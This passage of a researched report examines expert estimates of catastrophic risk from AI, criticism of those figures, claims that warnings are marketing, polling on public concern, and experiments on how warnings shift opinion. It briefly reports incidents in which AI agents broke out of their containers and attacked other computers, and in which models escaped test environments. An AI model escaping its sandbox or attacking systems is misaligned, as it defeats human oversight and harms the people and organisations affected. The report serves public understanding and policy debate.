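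*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of harms over a shorter period. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their ratings. They rated the severity of the risks in which they had expertise, under two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies add no new safeguards, and the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. The average was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. In the second, with practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to 12%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

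"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an AI failure that crashed a stock market without killing anyone could qualify. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. They also caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reported a single 10% chance that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

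The panel's experts agreed much more on who should act than on which risks concerned them most. For nearly all the risks, they assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But when they chose their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. In Field's survey, safety researchers mostly wanted to build human-level or stronger AI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were spread across the options. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But slowing and stopping are very different policies, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had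 disagreed about even the mildest form of slowing.

### The dispute over the numbers

After Coxon resigned in September 2026, several insiders published their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was giving his personal view and rated the risk from current models as low. The estimates differ in size, time span and conditions.

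| Person | Estimate | Period | Outcome and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Not stated | Existential catastrophe |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "doesn't seem unreasonable" | Possibly a decade | Death of all humans |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Next decade | Death of all humans |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Not stated | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Not stated | Extinction |
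| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | Not stated | Existential catastrophe |

Hinton's figure matches the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, so he is close to the middle of his field. Irving and Williams are far above it, but Williams could lower his estimate if governments agreed on a slowdown, without changing his view of the technology. Journalists have also been imprecise about the time periods. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's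 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

LeCun objects to the evidence behind the warnings, holding that the recent incidents are engineering failures. If so, companies can prevent them with better isolation and monitoring, and the incidents are weak evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Many of Field's respondents also thought catastrophic risks were overstated. If LeCun is right, escapes should become rare once companies apply ordinary security practice competently. His explanation will look much weaker if more capable models keep escaping from well-built test environments.

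Other critics reject the percentages. Abbass considers them unscientific. Gulf News reported that he thinks the situation "can be managed", though he wants governments to regulate AI and adapt as it develops. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out their objections in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can base a probability on the record of similar events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Nobody has a record of AI-caused extinctions or a tested theory of how one would happen, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and they cannot build a track record on an event that would happen at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

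This is a strong argument against treating 5% or 10% as a measurement. Hinton has said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, so his 10% is a guess, though by a very well-informed person. The argument applies equally to LeCun's near-zero figure, since calling the risk too small to matter is also a judgement about its size. Governments routinely act on dangers they cannot quantify. An official who believes only that the risk is somewhere between 1% and 20% already has a reason to pay for testing and incident reporting, although probably not to ban a technology with large benefits. The uncertainty matters most for drastic proposals, such as a long pause.

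The estimates also depend on assumptions about how people will respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people, for depicting societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks fear of advanced AI could provoke protest, regulation and conflict before the technology arrives. This would make the scenarios less likely to unfold as written, but it would not clearly make the future safer, since he thinks serious social conflict is one possible result.

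### Are the warnings marketing?

Some sceptics think the warnings serve the companies' interests. One argument is that frightening statements make AI look powerful and worth investing in, and Gulf News noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to sell shares to the public soon. Another, known as regulatory capture, is that large companies want rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of this in October 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor that gave away its models and stood to lose from strict rules.

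Company staff do have something to gain. They draw salaries, many hold shares, and a warning can raise the value of their work on safety. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published a series of interviews with current and former laboratory employees. In them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, and Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks. These interviews are poor evidence of what staff in general think. Palisade found people through its contacts, safety teams are over-represented, and it had released only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews, as SMARTmania reported.

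People who resign are harder to accuse of selling a product. Coxon gave up his job at one of the leading companies, and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". When Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Right to Warn letter, left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He said he had expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares, but he could not have known that when he refused. A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it is not evidence that their warning is correct, and those who leave may still gain attention or a career in advocacy.

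The surveys are evidence against the idea that marketing created the concern. The AI Impacts respondents were mostly answering as published researchers, with no product to promote and no public credit for a frightening answer. The median was already 5% in the 2022 wave, before ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed. In Field's sample, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. One would expect the opposite if company interests were driving the worry, although fewer than twenty people in industry answered.

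None of this shows that a particular executive is sincere, and a company can exploit its staff's sincere fears. Comparing executives' public and private statements would help. If the warnings are marketing, executives should sound more alarmed in front of investors and customers than among colleagues. Coxon described the opposite. In his post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and that he hears the same people express fear. He is one witness with a strong view, but internal messages released through a lawsuit or an official inquiry could confirm or refute his account.

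Lobbying records could be used to test the claim about regulatory capture. A company seeking protection from competitors would probably support licences and paperwork that burden everyone, and resist rules that apply only to the largest developers. Support for a coordinated slowdown is ambiguous evidence, because a slowdown would cost the leading companies revenue but could also preserve their lead. A company that slowed down alone would give much clearer evidence of its motives, since it would lose revenue while its rivals caught up. Irving thinks the companies could slow down alone, and that they exaggerate how much the need for coordination stops them.

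## News coverage and opinion polls before and after the warnings

In October 2026, nearly two thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but at most about 1% named technology as the country's most important problem. Since 2023, fear that AI could end humanity has risen sharply among American liberals but not among conservatives. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed, because they coincided with new products, security incidents and worries about jobs.

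### Coverage and view counts

Jacob Coxon spoke to both CNN and Fox News after he resigned in September 2026, reaching liberal and conservative viewers. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described a "dramatic flood" of articles, op-eds and interviews after his post and Dario Amodei's essay, but it gave no count.

To measure how news coverage changed, researchers would have to collect every AI story that a fixed set of outlets published before and after the warnings, and apply a written rule for deciding which ones concern catastrophic risk. They could then report the number of those stories or their share of all AI coverage. Suppose the outlets ran 1,000 AI stories in June, 50 of them about catastrophic risk, and 3,000 in September, including 150 about catastrophic risk. Readers would have had three times as many chances to come across the danger, but its share of AI coverage would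 have stayed at 5%. The number matters more for whether the public heard the warnings, and the share for whether editors changed their view of the subject. It would also help to record whom journalists quoted, because a story that quotes Yann LeCun disagreeing with Geoffrey Hinton probably worries readers less than one that quotes Hinton alone.

Warnings and incidents would be hard to separate even in a careful count of news coverage. In September the journalist Stephen Witt argued for a global pause in The New York Times. According to Common Dreams, he wrote about both AI agents that broke out of their containers and attacked other computers, and insiders' support for "Pacing the Frontier". He said the incidents had convinced him.

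The Common Dreams opinion piece that described the flood gives no source for its count of 153 million views of Coxon's post, so the number is unconfirmed. Social media platforms generally count a view when a post appears on a screen, so one person can produce several views, and someone who scrolls past a post counts as much as someone who reads it. Even a confirmed total would not show how many people saw the post, where they lived, or whether they believed or remembered it.

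### Fear of extinction since 2023

Polls that repeat a question word for word are the best record of whether opinion has changed. On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter became news, YouGov (2023), an online polling company, asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November. By then Hinton had left Google, hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement and 28 countries had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, but the share who were very or somewhat concerned was 43%. The share who were not at all concerned had grown from 17% to 23%.

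MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported on a survey of 1,110 adults, conducted a year later with nearly identical wording, that found only 36% concerned. The next poll results come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares 2023 with September 2026.

| Date | Source | Who answered | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
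|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 US adults | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | MarketingProfs | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| 2023, by ideology | YouGov | US liberals and conservatives | 42% and 45% |
| September 2026, by ideology | YouGov | US liberals and conservatives | 61% and 44% |

If the warnings of May 2023 frightened Americans, the effect had worn off by November. The pause letter's effect is harder to judge because even the April poll came after it, so concern might have jumped in the last days of March and then slowly declined.

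In a British series that goes back further, YouGov (2023) has asked people since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, and the figure was still low in February 2022, but it had risen ten points by mid-2023. YouGov mentioned ChatGPT and the extinction statement as possible reasons. Both appeared between those last two dates, so the series cannot show which mattered more.

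"Concerned" is also an ambiguous word. Rethink Priorities, a research group that polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, noted that respondents might mean how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. It asked about these separately and found much less alarm. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about harm from AI. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Depending on the question, a newspaper could have reported that month that almost half of Americans feared extinction by AI or that fewer than one in ten expected it soon.

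### How large a change has to be

Pollsters interview samples, so two polls can differ by several points when nobody has changed their mind. Take two polls of 1,000 people each, in which 43% and then 48% say they are concerned. If both are simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points.

The margin of error for a change between two polls is larger than the 3.1 points for each poll alone, because both polls contribute error. A five-point rise just exceeds that margin, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

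Real polls are less precise than this. Pollsters give more weight to people from groups under-represented in the sample, which increases the error. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026 and reported a margin of 2.5 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.2. The same adjustment raises the margin on the difference in the example from 4.4 to about 5 points, so the rise can no longer be distinguished from chance.

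By this standard, the drop from 46% to 43% during 2023 is weak evidence that concern fell, but decent evidence that it did not rise much. Chance cannot plausibly explain the 19-point increase among liberals, because even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points before weighting.

### Support for a slowdown

In the spring of 2023, more Americans supported a pause than opposed one. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% against when its question mentioned technology leaders on both sides. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour with three other wordings. About 70% of Rethink Priorities' respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

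Support for a pause was no higher in September 2026. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei published his essay. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. The question differed from the 2023 ones, so the polls do not show that support fell. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the same research, explained that respondents who favoured the pause had to agree that AI is already advanced enough. Someone who wants a pause for safety but hopes for much better medical AI later might hesitate over that wording.

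Milder statements attract more agreement. In October a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (AP, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News reported that Americans wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

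Attitudes to other countries complicate the demand for a slowdown. Most of CBS News' respondents also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down more than the United States, but China would have little reason to agree to that. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, Irtafax reported, 44% supported a pause, yet nearly half thought the country should not fall behind others even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults rated competition with China as highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control. But respondents rated each aim separately and did not have to choose between them.

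A question about an agreement that bound both countries would test support for international rules more directly. Answers to a question about pausing AI cannot replace it, because one respondent may imagine a treaty and another an American company stopping alone. The poll result that supporters of the *Statement on Superintelligence* cite most has a similar limitation. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This shows strong support for a condition, but not who should enforce it or whether Americans would accept foreign inspectors.

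### Parties and countries

Concern about AI did not follow party lines in 2023. YouGov found that conservatives were slightly more worried about extinction than liberals. Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause did not differ by political identity, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name AI as the most probable cause of human extinction, by 6% to 3%. As late as October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its full statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern.

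By the autumn of 2026 several polls showed a gap between left and right in concern about AI, though its size varied by question. In YouGov's poll, concern about extinction was 17 points higher among liberals than conservatives. In the Politico poll, 58% of voters on the left and 44% of those on the right wanted a pause. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. CBS News reported in September that views did not closely follow partisanship, but its questions covered a wider range of topics, from medical discoveries to jobs.

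Politics may explain much of the growth in liberals' concern. Americans tend to think worse of the country's condition when the other party holds the White House. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports that 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats called inflation a very big problem in May 2024, under Joe Biden. In April 2026, under Trump, 55% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Democrats may worry about AI for the same reason, and they may trust it less because Trump champions it. His dismissal of the warnings could also have reassured conservatives who would otherwise have become more worried.

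The gap probably began before the summer. In a survey published by March 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Liberals' worry should fall once a Democrat is in office if distrust of the president explains the gap, but it should last if liberals have found the warnings more convincing.

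In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The survey ended on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked.

Opinion seems to differ less between countries than between American parties. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. Support for a pause ranged only from 45% to 51%. Americans were more likely than average to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, at 17% compared with 12% across the six countries. Politico observed that caution about fast development was common across the political spectrum in Europe and Canada, and that political differences were clearer in the United States.

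Britons were already worried before the warnings of 2026. An earlier YouGov survey of 1,287 adults, in December, found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The word "eventually" and the vaguer "threat" make this statement easier to agree with than the American one about the end of the human race, so the 75% does not prove that Britons are more frightened than Americans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further increase in September 2026, after a week of warnings.

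### Worry and salience

Voters can worry about AI and still care more about almost everything else. Each month the American polling company Gallup asks people, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" They answer in their own words, according to the July questionnaire (Gallup, 2026), so nothing in the question reminds them of AI.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that "advancement of computers/technology" made up no more than 1% of answers at any point between April and October 2026. In October, 26% named the government and 17% named inflation. The Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all happened during those months but did not noticeably raise AI's salience.

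The category may miss some people, since a worker who expects AI to take her job might answer "unemployment", and Gallup would count her under that heading. The figure is also too small to show slight changes, because 1% of a sample of 1,000 is ten people. But if AI had become a leading concern for even 5% of Americans, the table would almost certainly show it.

Saad (2026) similarly reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top issues in late October, just before the congressional elections. In an April survey of senior congressional staff, published in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters, while 93% included inflation and the rising cost of living.

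In June, Britain's official statistics office, the ONS, found that adults most often named the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%) as important issues facing the country. When it asked about possible harms from AI, people mostly chose ones that could affect their daily lives, most often difficulty in telling whether news is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater risk of cybercrime (63%). The survey took place before the July incident.

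Eight in ten Americans think it very important to keep AI under control, yet almost nobody calls AI the top problem. One reason is that AP-NORC's respondents could call every aim on the list important, while Gallup's had to think of an issue unprompted and put it ahead of the price of food. Extinction is also an odd thing to rank against daily expenses. But even when Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, and 42% chose nuclear war.

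Issues that voters care little about can become important to them quickly. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American political magazine, the pollster Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. His colleague Lakshya compared AI with abortion. Polls had not shown how badly the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The comparison is imperfect because losing a legal right affects people directly, while the break-in at Hugging Face affected few people outside the technology industry. An AI incident that emptied bank accounts or closed hospitals would be a better test of whether a crisis makes voters care more about AI.

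### Products, incidents and jobs

The warnings of 2023 and 2026 both coincided with other possible causes of worry, so their effect on public opinion is hard to isolate. In 2023 the main other cause was the technology itself, because millions of people had just tried ChatGPT. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using a chatbot may make people worry, or people who follow technology may both use chatbots and read the warnings. AI use has since become common. By June 2025, 48% of Americans had used AI to look up the answer to a question, according to YouGov.

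Public worry about jobs had grown before the warnings of 2026. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who called unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026. In May, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expected AI to cause civil unrest. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that 54% of British adults were worried about employment, up 13 points in a year.

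The concern also became more specific. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Such fears seem to affect how people view AI in general. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. A rise in worry about AI in September could therefore be due more to layoffs than to what Coxon wrote.

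However, concern about jobs was not entirely separate from the warnings. In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and nearly six in ten people surveyed by King's College London agreed. He warned about unemployment before he called for slower AI development, and some of the people who feared for their jobs may have heard him.

Outages in the autumn also made polls about AI harder to interpret. In its poll of 20 to 23 November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 American citizens whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more. Those questions came after others about air traffic outages, whether a cyberattack had caused them, and how worried people were about cyberattacks. People who have just been thinking about failing computers may give gloomier answers about AI. To compare the result with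 an earlier poll, pollsters need to keep both the wording and the preceding questions the same.

### Which comparisons can separate the causes

Frequent polling helps most in separating the effects of warnings and incidents, because they usually happen on different days. Suppose a pollster had asked the same question every week from June to October 2026. If worry had jumped in late July, when OpenAI acknowledged its part in the break-in, and stayed level after Coxon resigned, the incident would be the better explanation. A jump in the week of his resignation would be evidence that the warning had an effect, although that week also brought other news about AI. The Politico and CBS News polls show what people thought in the days after Amodei's essay, but without earlier answers to the same questions, they cannot show whether he had changed their minds.

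Pollsters can also ask whether people have heard of a particular warning, and compare those who have with those who haven't. If hardly anyone recognises Coxon's name or story, his post cannot have persuaded many people directly, however many views it had. If many people have heard of him, the comparison is less useful, because people who follow AI news already differ from everyone else. In the late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, for example, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Pollsters could avoid much of this problem by interviewing the same people before and after a warning and comparing each person's answers.

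A question about something the warning did not mention can serve as a control. If fear of nuclear war rose as much as fear of AI between two polls, people had probably become gloomier in general. YouGov's question about "a technology" ending the human race could also serve as a control, if YouGov asked both versions at each date.

Comparisons between different questions are much less reliable, even when each poll is sound. In 2023, 22% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years. In September 2026, 63% told Public First that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. These figures don't show that fear nearly tripled, because the later question set no time limit and a risk can be "moderate" at odds of one in twenty, which few people would call "moderately likely".

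*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that expert statements, government actions and opinion surveys all point to a rising perception of the danger. Its evidence includes a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were concerned about extinction, along with support for the proposed six-month pause. A single poll cannot show a rise, and 43% was slightly below what YouGov had found in April of that year. The conclusion may still hold for American liberals in 2026, but only the repeated question supports it, and that question cannot show what changed people's minds.

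## What experiments show about how warnings change minds

People who have just read or watched a warning about AI rate the danger slightly higher than they otherwise would. Randomised experiments show this more convincingly than polls can. The experiments also provide little evidence that warnings of extinction make people care less about harms such as bias and job losses. But most participants were online volunteers who read a single short text, and nobody seems to have questioned them again weeks later.

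### Why random assignment helps

Experimenters randomly choose who sees a warning, which avoids a problem with polls: people who follow AI news already differ from everyone else. With enough participants, the group that sees the warning and the group that doesn't will be alike on average in age, politics, interest in technology and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the warning must be the cause.

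The average treatment effect is the average answer if everyone saw the warning minus the average answer if nobody did. Experimenters can't observe both answers from the same person, so they estimate the effect by subtracting the control group's average from that of the group that saw the warning. If readers of a warning rate the danger at 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the control group rates it at 3.0, the estimated effect is 0.3 points. That average could result from everyone moving a little, or from three people in ten moving a full point while the rest didn't change their ratings.

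Participants in an experiment read what the experimenter gives them, so experiments can estimate how a warning affects people who pay attention to it, but not how many people pay attention. Outside experiments, most people scroll past most warnings.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some of the sharpest critics of the 2023 letters also wanted strict regulation of AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose critique of language models the pause letter had cited, replied that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risks in public debate, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The UK House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, according to *How could the United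 Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but warned that these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

The distraction argument depends on the claim that present harms would get more attention if people talked less about extinction. In one version, talk of existential risk creates hype, the hype attracts investment, and the investment draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that people worried about extinction because of the fast development that followed. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily reduce attention to present harms. But it accepts that technology executives could cause a distraction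 by resisting regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the argument holds for individuals. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website where researchers find survey participants. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, how much they would matter, or all three.

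The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. Participants in the third experiment also answered on a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, we would expect three or four to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

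If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi reported seven estimates of this effect. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
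|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| May 2024, US and UK | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May 2024, US and UK | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June 2024, US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024, US | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024, US | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| June 2024, US | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

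Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if anything the extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about present harms too. The exception is the May result for impact, a drop that only just missed significance. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in June, with more participants, the drop did not reappear. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as May's. June was not an exact repeat, because half of the May participants were British and each rated only one statement of each kind.

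This is good evidence that people can worry about both. But the critics were largely concerned with institutions, where attention is scarcer because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. An editor who runs a long article on extinction may drop one about a biased welfare algorithm, even if every reader would have cared about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure newspaper space or legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings do not show what happens to funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

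Testing this would mean counting hearings, grants and news stories about present harms before and after the major warnings. If the warnings brought AI more attention overall, the number of hearings on those harms could rise even as their share of all AI hearings fell, and the critics' complaint would then be much weaker. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

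### What kind of warning works

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The article about only the dangers raised people's assessment of existential risk the most and produced the most support for a six-month pause. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest of seven risk ratings, compared with 2% of the control group.

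Fear was less useful for building support for regulation. All three articles made people more likely to favour a federal agency for AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Those readers also found their article more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work. Someone who wants a pause might therefore choose a different tone from someone who wants a regulator. The evidence is tentative, because the study used only one article for each tone and the articles may have differed in other ways. Johanna also warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

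Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject for warnings, whatever their tone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit they inferred this from research on other subjects. The Oxford experiment counts against the first claim, since people who read only about the dangers were more worried afterwards, at least for a few minutes.

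Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

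Forcing people to choose between messages produces a ranking, but the lowest-ranked message may still persuade someone who would otherwise have read nothing. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether respondents' views changed, so its result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines did change answers. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and people are often wrong about what would make them sign a petition or contact a politician. In focus groups, participants who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

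An experiment on warnings about jobs gives more reason to doubt that the most popular theme would lead people to make political demands. In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three short texts in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The texts differed in the date they gave, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three texts taken together made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

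Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs; forecasts with earlier dates did not. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found the 2060 forecast more believable. If this also applied to forecasts of catastrophe, researchers who expect one soon would have to choose between giving their real forecast and giving one that people are more likely to believe. But the experiment took place more than two years before the incidents of 2026, and forecasts of imminent change may seem more plausible now.

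Stories about individual victims may be slightly more persuasive than statistics. In an honours project that Tabi Ward led, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions described one victim and others gave statistics. All the stories increased concern, but those about an individual raised it by only 0.06 points more, according to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The most compelling story was fictional, about someone killed or injured by an AI-designed nerve agent, so stories may also work for risks that have had no victims yet, such as human extinction.

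### Studies without a control group

Two studies that measured people's views before and after a warning found larger effects on some participants, but are weaker evidence. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, surveyed ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the group's *Paper Summary*, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

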